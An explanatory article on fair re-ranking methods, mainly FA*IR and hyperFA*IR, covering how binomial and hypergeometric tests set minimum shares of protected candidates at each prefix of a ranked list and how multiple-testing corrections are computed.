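# Greedy re-ranking with a minimum share of protected candidates at every prefix: FA*IR and related methods

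## Ranked lists, protected groups and why every prefix is checked

The FA\*IR algorithm reorders a ranked list of people so that members of a chosen group do not become too rare near the top. It starts from a list sorted by score, such as the results of a recruiter's search for engineers, and changes the order only where the group would otherwise fall below a minimum. Zehlike, Hajian and colleagues (2017) introduced the method for job search and similar settings in *FA\*IR*. Cartier van Dissel, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues (2025) adapted it to small pools of candidates, such as the applicants for a single workshop, in *hyperFA\*IR*.

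### Scores, positions and groups

A score-based ranking sorts candidates by score, highest first. The survey *Fairness in Ranking* (Zehlike, Yang and Stoyanovich, 2021) gives an example with eight college applicants. The score is the sum of a school grade and two test results, each on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Position | Applicant | Sex | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | male | 14 |
| 2 | C | male | 12 |
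| 3 | D | female | 11 |
| 4 | E | male | 10 |
| 5 | F | female | 8 |
| 6 | K | female | 7 |
| 7 | L | male | 6 |
| 8 | O | female | 4 |

The college interviews the first four applicants in order. Half the applicants are women, but only one of the four interviews goes to a woman. The FA\*IR paper calls such a list "color-blind" because the sorting ignored sex. The score may still reflect unequal opportunities. For example, if airlines give Black pilots fewer chances to fly, a ranking by flight hours will place them lower. Because positions are relative, nobody can move up without somebody else moving down.

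In law, a protected group is one whose members share a characteristic on which others may not discriminate. *Fairness in Information Access Systems* (Ekstrand, Das and colleagues, 2022) lists race, color, religion, gender, disability and age among the characteristics that US law covers. In re-ranking, the term means whichever group the method guarantees a minimum share for, and everyone else is non-protected. Women are the usual example, but the protected group can be men in a field where they are scarce.

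### Where the reader stops

Counting the women in a whole ranked list is not enough to check whether they are fairly represented, because their share can be much lower near the top. In January 2017, Zehlike and colleagues collected the first 40 profiles returned for "economist" on XING, a careers site used mostly in German-speaking countries. The first profile belonged to a woman and the next nine to men, so women made up 10% of the top 10, compared with 27% of the top 40.

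Those figures mean that 11 of the 40 were women. One was in the top 10, and the other ten filled a third of the remaining places. A recruiter who looks at two profiles sees one woman and one man. The share of women falls to 20% after five profiles and 10% after ten. No single percentage describes this list, because the share depends on where the reader stops.

The example illustrates the problem but does not measure how common it is. The researchers selected three of their 54 searches that showed a clear difference between the top 10 and the top 40. They also did not know how XING ordered its results and assumed that gender played some part.

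People who read such lists stop at different points. For *The Initial Screening Order Problem*, Alvarez, Mastropietro and Ruggieri (2023) worked with the human resources staff of a large European company, who aimed to spend about a minute on each candidate. They found that some searches covered the entire pool of applicants, while others covered only part of it. A partial search is enough for a screener who wants a certain number of people meeting the basic requirements, but the screener may never look at a good candidate far down the list.

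How far people read down a list also varies between services. Sapiezynski, Zeng and colleagues (2019) point out in *Quantifying the Impact of User Attention on Fair Group Representation* that someone using a web search engine may look at a handful of results, while someone hiring may read dozens of résumés. They show that the same ranking can look biased against a group or in its favor, depending on how quickly attention is assumed to fade down the list.

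Readers are unlikely to correct for this themselves. In the interviews for *Mapping Stakeholder Needs to Multi-Sided Fairness in Candidate Recommendation for Algorithmic Hiring* (2025), two recruiters believed that rank reflected only their own search criteria, and none of the recruiters considered whether they could spot a skewed list.

FA\*IR checks every prefix of a ranking. A prefix is the first *i* positions of a list, for any *i*, so the prefix of length three in the table above is B, C, D. Checking every prefix is a stricter requirement than balance in the top four as a whole, as the eight applicants show. Swapping E and F gives B, C, D, F, which has two women among four, but an interviewer who stops after two has met only men. Moving D above C as well gives B, D, C, F, with one woman in the first two and two in the first four. Under this check, the many women in the lower part of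 the XING list also cannot make up for the absence of women from positions 2 to 10.

Because FA\*IR checks every prefix, the user does not have to guess where readers stop, but Sapiezynski and colleagues object that it does not model attention at all. If the first nine places must include at least two women, a list with women at positions 1 and 2 and a list with women at positions 5 and 9 both meet the requirement, although the women in the first list will probably get far more attention.

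### A minimum, which is not a quota

The user chooses a target share *p*, the minimum proportion of protected candidates that the list should reflect. It may come from a law or a voluntary commitment. Zehlike and colleagues mention a US goal that 12% of workers in federal agencies be people with disabilities, and a Spanish rule that women make up at least 40% of candidates in larger voting districts. Another common choice is the group's share of the applicant pool. The algorithm cannot determine whether a gap between groups is unjust, so the user must make that judgment.

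From the target share, a binomial test produces the minimum table, *m*, in which *m(i)* is the fewest protected candidates allowed in the first *i* positions. For a target of 40%, the FA\*IR paper gives these values:

| Length of prefix | 1 to 4 | 5 to 8 | 9 to 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum number of protected candidates | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The table sets a minimum of two protected candidates in the first nine positions, although 40% of nine is 3.6. The minimum is lower because the share in a small group varies by chance. It excludes only counts that would rarely occur if the true share were 40%. A correction for repeated testing, not yet applied here, can only lower these values. A list that meets the minimum at every prefix satisfies ranked group fairness.

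The XING list for "economist" meets the minimums in this table up to position 8 and fails at position 9, where it has one woman and needs two. The list for "copywriter" fails sooner, because its first five profiles all belong to men. In the search for "market research analyst", the protected group is men, who hold two of the first ten places. That list passes at a target of 40% and fails at 50%, which requires three.

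The method sets a minimum number of protected candidates, not an exact quota or a cap, so a ranking can include more than the minimum. If women were the protected group in the search for analysts, where they hold eight of the first ten places, the method would not change the ranking.

The minimum is also more lenient than its name may suggest. For a target of 50%, the minimum in the same paper's table is one protected candidate in the first four positions and two in the first seven, so men and women need not alternate. The original order of the eight applicants already meets this minimum, so FA\*IR would leave it unchanged, with one woman among the four interviewed.

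### Measuring what a reordering changes

Researchers use the term in-group order, meaning the order of candidates within one group, when they describe the effects of re-ranking. In the balanced order B, D, C, F, followed by E, K, L, O, the men appear as B, C, E, L and the women as D, F, K, O, as in the original list. FA\*IR always preserves in-group order, so it may place a woman above a man with a higher score, but never above a woman with a higher score.

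Kendall tau distance is the number of pairs that two rankings put in opposite order. Only two of the 28 pairs of applicants have changed order (C and D, and E and F), so the distance is 2.

NDCG, short for normalized discounted cumulative gain, is a ranking-quality score from 0 to 1 that gives more weight to the top positions. The calculation divides each candidate's score *q* by a number that grows with the position, and adds up the results:

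$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{q_i}{\log_2(i+1)}$$

NDCG then divides this sum by the sum for the score-based ranking. The sum is 31.4 for the first four places of the original list and 30.4 for B, D, C, F, so the NDCG is 0.97. This assumes the scores are correct. If they understate the women's ability, some of the apparent loss of 0.03 is not real.

### Where in the process to intervene

Some fairness methods change the data before a model learns from it (pre-processing), some change what the model learns (in-processing), and others reorder the finished output (post-processing). FA\*IR is a post-processing method and needs only the sorted list and each candidate's group. In their survey, Zehlike and colleagues say the advantage of post-processing is that it guarantees a share of visibility in the actual list, whereas in-processing considers fairness only on the training data and cannot guarantee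 it for new candidates. Unlike pre-processing, which deals with bias early, post-processing does not correct the source of a biased score. Zehlike and colleagues also warn that intervening as late as the point of decision may invite a legal challenge.

### Where the idea came from

The survey credits Yang and Stoyanovich (2016), in *Measuring Fairness in Ranked Outputs*, with the first formal treatment of fairness that takes position into account. They proposed measures of unfairness and did not yet have a reliable way to repair a list. Their simplest measure, rND, compares the protected group's share in the top 10, the top 20 and so on with its share in the whole list:

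$$\text{rND} = \left(\frac{d_{10}}{\log_2 10} + \frac{d_{20}}{\log_2 20} + \dots + \frac{d_N}{\log_2 N}\right) \Big/ Z$$

Here $d_{10}$ is the absolute difference between the group's share in the top 10 and its share in the whole list, $d_{20}$ is the same for the top 20, and so on. *N* is the length of the list, and *Z* is the largest value the sum could take, so 0 is the best result and 1 the worst. The logarithm makes a gap in the top 10 count twice as much as an equal gap in the top 100. In the XING search for economists, the group's share is 10% in the top 10 and 27.5% in the whole list, so $d_{10}$ is 17.5 percentage points. A variant called rKL replaces the simple difference with a standard distance between probability distributions and can handle more than two groups. Another variant, rRD, compares the protected group with the non-protected group directly and makes sense only when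 the protected group is at most half of the population.

Yang and Stoyanovich tested the measures on records of nearly 7,000 criminal defendants, ranked by a software score for the risk of reoffending. The rND was 0.44 with Black defendants as the protected group and 0.15 with women. Because the formula uses absolute differences, readers can't tell from either number whether the group was over- or underrepresented at the top. A minimum share, by contrast, is violated only when there are too few protected candidates. *Comparing Fair Ranking Metrics* (2020) groups these measures under the name "prefix fairness", though they are calculated only at every tenth position. In a list of ten people, the only checkpoint is the whole list, where the gap is zero in any order.

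In the same paper, Yang and Stoyanovich created test rankings with a series of weighted coin tosses. Each toss decided whether the next place went to the best remaining protected candidate or the best remaining non-protected one. FA\*IR uses this procedure as its model of a fair ranking, with the coin weighted to the target share.

Celis, Straszak and Vishnoi (2017), in *Ranking with Fairness Constraints*, treated fair ranking as an optimization problem. The user sets a lower and an upper bound on the number of members of each group in every prefix, and the algorithms look for the most valuable ranking within those bounds. Setting the two bounds equal produces an exact quota, and dropping the upper bound leaves only a minimum. They took the bounds as given and left open how to choose them.

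FA\*IR enforces a minimum number of protected candidates in every prefix, for a single protected group. It first calculates these minimums from the target share, then fills the list from the top. At each position, it takes the best remaining candidate from either group, unless the minimum requires another protected candidate. In that case, it takes the best remaining protected candidate.

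## Setting the minimum at each position with a binomial test

FA\*IR sets each minimum at the smallest number of protected candidates that a fair process could plausibly produce. This allows for chance, so the minimums are lower than the target share.

### A fair list as a series of coin tosses

The calculation starts from Yang and Stoyanovich's coin-toss procedure, in which a weighted coin decides which group supplies the next candidate. They designed it to generate lists with a known degree of unfairness. If the coin never lands on "protected", every non-protected candidate comes first, and if it always does, every protected candidate comes first. Zehlike and colleagues treat any list the procedure produces as fair when the coin's probability of landing on "protected" is the target share *p*.

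This is a narrow sense of "fair". A coin flip determines the group at each position, and scores matter only within each group, so the test uses only the sequence of groups. The model also assumes that neither group runs out, so Zehlike and colleagues assume at least *k* candidates in each group for a list of *k* places. With smaller pools, the test needs the hypergeometric distribution instead of the binomial.

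Because the tosses are independent, the number of protected candidates in the first *i* positions follows a binomial distribution. The probability of *x* or fewer is

$$F(x; i, p) = \sum_{j=0}^{x} \binom{i}{j}\, p^j (1-p)^{i-j}$$

A prefix with *x* protected candidates passes the test if *F(x; i, p)* > α. The significance level α is the accepted chance of rejecting a fair list, and Zehlike and colleagues use 0.1. The entry *m(i)* in the minimum table is the smallest *x* that passes. A higher α raises the minimums because the test rejects lists on weaker evidence.

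### Computing the entries

With a target share of 50% and α = 0.1, the test treats each place as a fair coin toss between a protected and a non-protected candidate. The chance of no protected candidate in the first three places is 0.125. That is above 0.1, so all three may go to non-protected candidates. For the first four places the chance is 0.0625, which is below 0.1, so the minimum rises to one at position 4.

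One protected candidate is enough up to position 6, where the chance of one or fewer is 7/64, or 0.109. At position 7 that chance falls to 8/128, or 0.0625, so the minimum rises to two. Two are still enough at position 8, where the chance of two or fewer is 37/256, or 0.145. At position 9 that chance falls to 46/512, or 0.090, so the minimum rises to three.

The table shows these minimums up to position 12, next to the simpler rule of multiplying the target by the position and rounding down.

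| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binomial test, α = 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| *p·i*, rounded down | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 6 |

The gap between the two rows keeps growing in absolute terms, but only with the square root of the position, so it shrinks as a share of the list. For long prefixes the minimum is close to

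$$p\,i - 1.28\sqrt{i\,p(1-p)}$$

where 1.28 is the value that corresponds to α = 0.1. At a target of 50%, the test requires 30% of the first ten places and 44% of the first hundred.

When the protected group is small, the test allows long stretches without a protected candidate. At a target of 10%, the chance of no protected candidate in 21 places is 0.9²¹, or 0.109, so the first 21 places may contain none. If the target is 12%, the US federal goal for workers with disabilities, the minimum stays at zero until position 19. A recruiter who reads only one page of results may therefore see nobody from the group, even though the list passes the test.

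### Tolerance or a plain proportion

In *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems*, LinkedIn engineers Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi (2019) describe a re-ranking system for LinkedIn Recruiter, a search tool for people who hire. The system uses the plain rule that each group must hold at least *p·i* of the first *i* places, rounded down. It also caps each group at *p·i* rounded up. They observe that for two groups their simplest algorithm resembles FA\*IR, except in how it calculates the minimum.

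The argument for tolerating some shortfall is that chance alone can cause one. Cartier van Dissel and colleagues point out that the top three places can easily all go to one group even if the two groups are equally large. With a fair coin, this happens a quarter of the time. They conclude that a fairness measure should flag a list only when the deviation is statistically significant. The plain rule makes no allowance for chance. Of the lists that ten tosses of a fair coin can produce, 55% break the plain rule at some point, compared with 13% for the binomial minimums in the table.

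Geyik and colleagues argue that the plain rule is simpler to explain than significance testing and gives recruiters a consistent experience. A recruiter who has learned that 40% of the sales associates in a city are women will find about the same share at the top of the search results. Few recruiters could explain why, under the binomial test, a 50% target can require only three protected candidates in the top ten.

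Which argument is stronger depends on what the minimum is for. Allowing for chance makes sense when auditing a single list to see whether it is suspicious, but it works against a promise to give a group a certain share. FA\*IR also tests each list separately, so it can miss a shortfall that repeats across lists. Suppose a site puts four women in the first ten places of every one of 1,000 searches, spread evenly enough that each list passes at every position with a target of 50%. Women then hold 4,000 of the 10,000 places, a result that a fair coin would practically never give.

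### Why testing every prefix needs a correction

So far, α has applied to each prefix separately. A list of 12 must pass the test at all 12 prefixes, so a fair list has several chances to fail. With the minimums above, 14.6% of fair lists fail somewhere in the first 12 places, although α is 10%. Zehlike and colleagues show that this rate rises as lists get longer. To bring the rate back to α, each test must use a stricter level, the adjusted significance α_c.

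A standard remedy is Šidák's correction. If *k* tests are independent and each wrongly rejects with probability α_c, then all of them pass with probability (1 − α_c)^k. Setting this equal to 1 − α gives

$$\alpha_c = 1 - (1-\alpha)^{1/k}$$

For 12 positions, the corrected significance level is 0.0087. At that level, the minimum number of protected candidates doesn't reach one until position 7 or two until position 11. The correction is much too conservative, because the test rejects only 1.1% of fair lists instead of the intended 10%.

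The reason is that the tests are not independent. The first ten places include the first nine, so a list that does well at position 9 will almost certainly do well at position 10. In the uncorrected table, a list with three protected candidates in the first nine places cannot fail at positions 10 or 11, because the minimum stays at three and the count of protected candidates can't fall. Only the four positions where the minimum rises can produce a new failure, but Šidák's formula treats all 12 positions as separate risks.

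### How AdjustSignificance finds the right level

Zehlike and colleagues instead calculate the actual rejection rate with an algorithm called AdjustSignificance. It builds the minimum table for a trial value of α_c, then divides the list into blocks that each end where the minimum rises. In the table above, the minimum rises at positions 4, 7, 9 and 12, so the blocks are 4, 3, 2 and 3 places long.

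Adding up the probabilities of every combination of counts that passes (one protected candidate in the first block and two in the second, and so on) is impractical for long lists, because the number of combinations multiplies with each block. It is enough to track how many protected candidates the list has so far and whether it has passed every check, since what happens later depends only on these.

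The algorithm therefore keeps a vector *S*, in which entry *S[x]* is the probability that a list has exactly *x* protected candidates so far and has not yet failed. At the start, *S[0]* is 1. For each block, the algorithm does two things:

1. It updates the vector for the new tosses. To reach a given total, a list can combine any earlier count with the right number of protected candidates in the new block, and the algorithm adds up the probabilities of all these routes.
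2. It sets one entry to zero. After block *j* the list needs at least *j* protected candidates, and every surviving list already had at least *j* − 1 after the previous block. The only lists that can fail are those with exactly *j* − 1, so the algorithm deletes their probability.

In the example, four tosses give no protected candidate with probability 1/16, and the algorithm removes that entry. A surviving list can then fail at position 7 in only one way, by having one protected candidate in the first four places (probability 4/16) and none in the next three (1/8). This removes another 4/128. The full calculation runs as follows:

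| End of block | Minimum | Lists that first fail here | Total rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position 4 | 1 | 6.3% | 6.3% |
| Position 7 | 2 | 3.1% | 9.4% |
| Position 9 | 3 | 3.5% | 12.9% |
| Position 12 | 4 | 1.7% | 14.6% |

The entries left in the vector at the end sum to the probability that a fair list passes, and one minus that sum is the rejection rate. A binary search then adjusts α_c to bring the rejection rate close to α, trying a smaller value when the rate is above α and a larger one when it is below.

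One trial takes O(*k*²) time, because each possible count within a block requires one pass through a vector of at most *k* entries, and the block lengths add up to at most *k*. The whole search takes O(*k*² log *k*) time, according to Cartier van Dissel and colleagues. The result depends on *k*, *p* and α but not on the candidates, so the search needs to run only once for each combination of these values. The search-engine plug-in presented in *FairSearch* (Zehlike, Sühr, Castillo and Kitanovski, 2019) stores the finished table and looks it up when a query arrives. *Fair Top-k Ranking with multiple protected groups* (Zehlike, Sühr and colleagues, 2022) handles two or more protected groups by replacing the binomial distribution with a multinomial one, which requires its own correction.

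These are some of the adjusted levels in the FA\*IR paper for α = 0.1:

| Target share | *k* = 40 | *k* = 100 | *k* = 1,000 | *k* = 1,500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | none | none | 0.0140 | 0.0122 |
| 30% | none | 0.0220 | 0.0103 | 0.0092 |
| 50% | 0.0313 | 0.0207 | 0.0096 | 0.0084 |
| 70% | 0.0293 | 0.0216 | 0.0094 | 0.0084 |

At a target of 50%, Šidák's formula would give about 0.001 for 100 positions and 0.0001 for 1,000. The calculated levels are about 20 and 90 times as high. Going from 100 positions to 1,000 only halves the calculated level, because most of the added tests overlap heavily with earlier ones.

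Zehlike and colleagues checked the calculation by generating fair lists with the coin-toss procedure and counting how many failed the test. They averaged over 10,000 runs, for lists of up to 1,000 places with α_c = 0.01 and up to 1,500 places with α_c = 0.05. The results closely matched the calculated curves. This confirms the arithmetic but does not test whether coin tosses are a good model of a fair list, because the simulation used the same model.

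Simulation can also replace the search. Cartier van Dissel and colleagues generate many random lists, calculate *F* at every prefix of each, and record the smallest value per list. A list fails at a given level exactly when its smallest value is at or below that level. So if α is 10%, α_c should be set at the 10th percentile of the smallest values. They developed this method for the hypergeometric test but report that it is often faster for the binomial test too. Estimating the rejection rate to within 0.001 with 90% confidence takes about 1.5 million random lists.

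### Short lists and low targets

The "none" entries in the table mark combinations for which no α_c gives a rejection rate of 10%, because the minimums are whole numbers. Lowering α_c slightly usually has no effect until one of the minimums drops by one or moves to a later position, and then the rejection rate drops abruptly.

For a list of 12 with a target of 50%, there is also no α_c at which the test rejects exactly 10% of fair lists. With α_c = 0.07, the minimum reaches three at position 10 instead of 9 and never reaches four, and the test rejects 11.1% of fair lists. With α_c = 0.06, the first two increases also come one position later, and the rate falls to 7.5%.

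The original procedure did not work for very short lists with a low target. Its developers later corrected this in *A Note on the Significance Adjustment for FA\*IR with Two Protected Groups* (Zehlike, Sühr and Castillo, 2020) by searching over tables instead of over values of α_c. They prove that lowering α_c never raises any minimum, so the possible tables for a given *k* and *p* form a single sequence from strict to lenient. The sum of a table's entries identifies its place in that sequence. The search stops at two adjacent tables and picks the one whose rejection rate is closer to α.

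The rejection rate closer to α can be slightly above it. The documentation of fani-lab's *Fair search core for Python*, a library that implements the method for lists of 10 to 400 places, includes an example with 20 places and a target share of 25%. The corrected table uses α_c = 0.078 and rejects 10.5% of fair lists. The documentation gives 11.5% for the uncorrected table, but this leaves out the last increase in the minimum, at position 20. Including it brings the rate to 14.7%, so the correction lowers the rate by more than the example suggests. Cartier van Dissel and colleagues define α_c more strictly, as the largest value that keeps the rejection rate at or below α. For the list of 12 above, their definition would select the table that rejects 7.5% of fair lists, while the 2020 procedure would select the one that rejects 11.1%.

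### How the correction lowers the guarantee

A smaller α_c protects fair lists from rejection, and it does so by lowering the minimums. The protected group bears the cost. The longer the list, the smaller α_c becomes, and it applies at every position, including the very top. These are the minimums for a target of 50%:

| Prefix | *p·i*, rounded down | Single test, α = 0.1 | Corrected for *k* = 100 | Corrected for *k* = 1,000 |
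|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 10 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| First 50 | 25 | 20 | 18 | 17 |
| First 100 | 50 | 44 | 40 | 38 |

The most troubling result is in the first row, where the guarantee for the first ten places depends on how many places the software re-ranks, even if nobody reads past the tenth. The XING list for "economist", with one woman in its first ten profiles, fails at position 7 without a correction and at position 9 with the correction for 40 places. With the correction for 1,000 places, the same ten profiles would pass. Users can avoid this by setting *k* to the number of places people are likely to read, but this brings back some of the guesswork that checking every prefix was supposed to remove.

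The final share can also end up below the target. In one experiment in the FA\*IR paper, Zehlike and colleagues used a software score to rank criminal defendants from least to most likely to reoffend, and selected the top 1,000. Black defendants, the protected group, made up 25% of the score-based ranking. With a target of 50%, FA\*IR raised this to 46%, which matches the corrected table's minimum of about 463 at position 1,000. The method moves lower-scoring protected candidates up only as far as the minimum requires, so when their scores are low, their share tends to end up at the minimum rather than the target.

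The protected share also fell short of the target in a ranking of 100 loan applicants by credit rating. With applicants under 25 as the protected group, a target of 20% raised their share from 9% to only 15%. The paper gives no α_c for this combination, and the uncorrected test requires 15 protected applicants at position 100. With applicants under 35 as the protected group, a target of 60% gave them 50% of the places. A user who wants to guarantee half of a list of 100 therefore has to set the target at about 60%.

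## Setting the minimum when the candidate pool is small

In FA\*IR's coin-toss model, the chance that the next candidate is protected is the same at position 50 as at position 1. In a real pool, that chance changes with every candidate placed, because nobody can appear twice. This matters little in a search over thousands of profiles, but it does matter for a workshop with 50 applicants. In hyperFA\*IR, Cartier van Dissel and colleagues replace the coin with random draws from the actual pool. They keep FA\*IR's way of moving candidates and change only how it sets the minimums.

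### Drawing without replacement

The running example is a conference with ten applicants, three of them protected. The chance of drawing a protected applicant first is 3/10. If the first two draws produce one applicant from each group, two of the remaining eight are protected, so the chance on the third draw is 1/4. If one applicant from each group is left for the last two places, the chance on the next draw is 1/2. With a coin weighted to the group's share, the chance would be 3/10 on every draw.

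Drawing this way tends to correct an early imbalance. *New Approach Fixes Flaw in Fairness Algorithms*, a news article from the Complexity Science Hub, the Vienna institute where the method originated, describes a conference with 50 applicants, 30% of them women. If the first five places go to men, 15 of the remaining 45 applicants are women, so the chance that the next person drawn is a woman rises from 30% to 33%.

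The procedure amounts to shuffling the whole pool like a deck of cards, which makes every order equally likely. For a pool of *n* candidates, *g* of them protected, the number of protected candidates in the first *i* places follows a hypergeometric distribution. The probability of *x* or fewer is

$$F(x; i, n, g) = \sum_{j=0}^{x} \frac{\binom{g}{j}\binom{n-g}{i-j}}{\binom{n}{i}}$$

As before, *m(i)* is the smallest *x* for which this probability exceeds the significance level. The formula uses the composition of the pool instead of a target share.

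The coin model gives its strangest results when the protected group is tiny. If one of ten candidates is protected, a random shuffle puts that person last 10% of the time. With a coin weighted to 10%, the person comes last whenever the first nine tosses all select unprotected candidates. This happens 39% of the time (0.9⁹), and the coin model counts all of these lists as fair.

The two models converge as the pool grows. If half the candidates are protected, the chance that the first four places all go to non-protected candidates is 0.0625 under the coin model. Under the hypergeometric model, it is 0.0621 in a pool of 1,000 and 0.024 in a pool of ten. According to Cartier van Dissel and colleagues, the models start to diverge when the prefix reaches about 10% of the pool. Beyond that length, the count of protected candidates varies less under the hypergeometric model, so a given shortfall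 is stronger evidence against the list. When the prefix reaches half the pool, the variance is about half that of the coin model.

### A pool of ten, half of them protected

The table compares the minimums for ten candidates, five of them protected, at α = 0.1 without a correction for repeated testing. The last row shows the fewest protected candidates that any ordering of this pool can have in each prefix. This number is above zero from position 6 on because only five candidates are non-protected.

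| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypergeometric minimum | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Binomial minimum | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Fewest possible | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

There are 120 ways to choose which seven of the ten candidates fill the first seven places. The lowest possible number of protected candidates is two, which requires all five non-protected candidates and two of the five protected ones. Ten of the 120 choices do this, so the probability is 10/120, or 0.083, which is below 0.1 and makes two too few. The probability of three or fewer is 60/120, or 0.5, so the minimum at position 7 is three.

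Under the binomial model, the probability of two or fewer protected candidates in seven places is 29/128, or 0.227, so two are enough. That figure includes the probability of lists with no protected candidate or only one, which this pool cannot produce.

The binomial minimum is higher than the fewest protected candidates possible only at positions 4 and 5, so the binomial test rejects a list only if the first four places all go to non-protected candidates. This happens in 2.4% of random orders. The hypergeometric test rejects a list if the first three places all go to non-protected candidates or the last three all go to protected ones, which happens in 14.3% of random orders.

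In the institute's conference example, 15 of the 50 applicants are women. If there are 20 places, a single test at α = 0.1 requires at least four women among the 20 selected under the hypergeometric model and at least three under the binomial. A proportional share would be six.

### Correcting for repeated tests by simulation

Like FA\*IR, hyperFA\*IR needs an adjusted significance level α_c, here to reduce the 14.3% to the intended 10%. Cartier van Dissel and colleagues find α_c with their simulation method. They use shuffles of the actual pool as the random lists and keep the lowest value of *F* from each.

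They chose simulation because they considered FA\*IR's exact calculation infeasible when draws depend on one another. That seems too pessimistic for two groups, because the chance of drawing a protected candidate next depends only on how many candidates from each group are already in the list. A program could therefore compute the exact rejection rate by tracking the number of protected candidates at each position, much as AdjustSignificance does.

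For ten candidates, the exact answer is easy to work out by hand because five protected and five non-protected candidates can be arranged in only 252 patterns. Any α_c from 0.024 to just below 0.083 keeps the rejection rate within 10%. The minimum at position 7 then drops to two and the minimum at position 3 to zero, so the protected group loses its guaranteed place among the first three. The corrected test rejects a list only if the first four places all go to non-protected candidates or the last four all go to protected ones. This happens in 10 of the 252 patterns, or 4.0%. Because the minimums are whole numbers and the pool is so small, no α_c gives a rejection rate between 4.0% and the permitted 10%.

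The number of simulated lists determines the precision. With *N* lists, the estimated rejection rate is within ε of the true one, with confidence 1 − β, if

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\beta)}{2N}}$$

At 90% confidence, this formula gives the 1.5 million lists mentioned earlier for an error of 0.001, and about 15,000 for an error of 0.01. The program can reuse the same simulated lists for any number of tested positions, because it only has to take the lowest value over fewer or more positions.

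Cartier van Dissel and colleagues report a speed test on the code page for their Python package. For a list of 2,000, their simulation took 37 seconds, while FA\*IR's published code took 2,816 seconds (about 47 minutes). They used 100,000 simulated lists, which gives an error of about 0.004. With 1.5 million lists, the simulation should take around nine minutes. For short lists, where the hypergeometric model matters most, it is slightly slower than FA\*IR's search.

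### A fairness score for a single list

The simulation also gives any observed list a score, which is the proportion of random lists whose lowest value is at least as low as the observed list's. A score of 4% means that 4% of random lists are at least as unfavorable to the protected group at their worst point. The list fails if its score is below α.

The package documentation uses a list of ten in which the protected candidates hold positions 5, 7, 8, 9 and 10. The lowest value of *F* is 0.024, at positions 4 and 6. Ten of the 252 patterns have a value that low, so the score is 0.040. The documentation prints 0.023 instead. This may be because small numerical differences break the tie between the two positions, so the program misses some of the equally unfavorable patterns. If it checked only one of the two positions, it would count 6 of the 252 patterns, which gives 0.024.

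The score measures how surprising a list would be under random ordering, which depends only partly on the size of the gap. The same shares in a larger pool give a lower score, because they are less likely to arise by chance. Two lists with the same score can therefore have quite different gaps if their pools differ in size.

### Why a fair top implies a fair bottom

The protected candidates who are not in the first *i* places must be in the remaining *n* − *i*, so under any model, too few at the top means too many at the bottom. Under the hypergeometric model, the two are also equally improbable, because a shuffled list read from the bottom up is still a shuffled list. A two-sided test, which checks for both too few and too many protected candidates, therefore gives the same result for the first *i* places as for the remaining *n* − *i*.

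In the pool of ten, the uncorrected minimum of three protected candidates by position 7 also means that at most two can be in the last three places. The binomial model sets no corresponding limit on the remaining places. Once one group runs out, the other fills the rest of the ranking, and the ranking still counts as fair under the model.

The gap is large in bigger pools too. For 100 candidates, 30 of them protected, Cartier van Dissel and colleagues calculate an α_c of 1.59% when they test all 100 positions. The minimum at position 90 is then 24, so at most six protected candidates can be in the last ten places. FA\*IR's corrected minimum at the same position is below 20, so all of the last ten could be protected. That minimum has no effect, because there are only 70 non-protected candidates and the first 90 places always include at least 20 protected ones.

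Cartier van Dissel and colleagues argue that the lower positions matter for waiting lists, housing allocation and public services, where people far down a list may still get something. The guarantee covers only the prefixes the user tests. Testing the first 20 of 50 places limits the total number of protected candidates in the last 30, but doesn't control where they appear among those 30.

### Three university cohorts

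Cartier van Dissel and colleagues applied both models to student records from an elite university that had expanded low-income enrollment through a government scholarship program. They ranked students by grade point average and tested three cohorts at α = 10%.

| Cohort | Protected group | Pattern | hyperFA\*IR score | Binomial model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Low-income students (58%) | Too few, except at the very top | 4.11%, fails | Fails, with a higher score |
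| Second | Low-income students (32%) | In proportion | Above 70%, passes | Above 70%, passes |
| Third | Women | Too many, except at the very top | 1.68%, fails | Passes |

The first cohort has 56 students, and the researchers tested all 56 prefixes for under-representation, with an α_c of 1.88%. They chose this one-sided test after seeing that low-income students were under-represented, and choosing the direction after seeing the data makes a low score easier to get. Testing in both directions could at most double the score, to 8.2%, so the ranking would still fail.

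The models give different results for the third cohort. All the women appear in roughly the first 70% of the list, so the rest are all men. A shuffle would rarely produce this pattern, but it is unremarkable in the coin model because a group that comes up often early on runs out. A minimum for women would not detect it, since the top has more than enough women. To detect it, the user has to test for over-representation of women or make men the protected group.

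The case study compares how two tests judge existing rankings, but does not establish why the grades differ. A failing score means only that a random order would rarely look like this. If the women in the third cohort simply earned better grades, the score would be just as low. Cartier van Dissel and colleagues set this question aside by assuming that position should not depend on group, though they acknowledge that some differences between groups can be justified.

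### Targets above the group's share of the pool

The basic hypergeometric model can only use the group's share of the pool as its target. That is a poor standard if the pool is skewed, for example because few women study engineering. FA\*IR allows any target, but in a small pool it may require more protected candidates than there are. With a target of 50% and a list of 100, its corrected minimum at position 100 is 40, which is impossible to meet if the pool has only 30 protected candidates.

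Cartier van Dissel and colleagues solve this by weighting the draw. Each protected candidate gets ω tickets in the lottery and each non-protected candidate gets one. They choose ω so that the first draw hits the target share *p*. If *s* is the group's share of the pool, then

$$\omega = \frac{p}{1-p} \cdot \frac{1-s}{s}$$

With a target of 50% and a pool share of 30%, ω is 2.33. The 30 protected candidates then hold 70 tickets in total, as many as the 70 non-protected candidates. If the target equals the pool share, ω is 1 and the draw is an ordinary shuffle. The resulting counts follow Wallenius' noncentral hypergeometric distribution.

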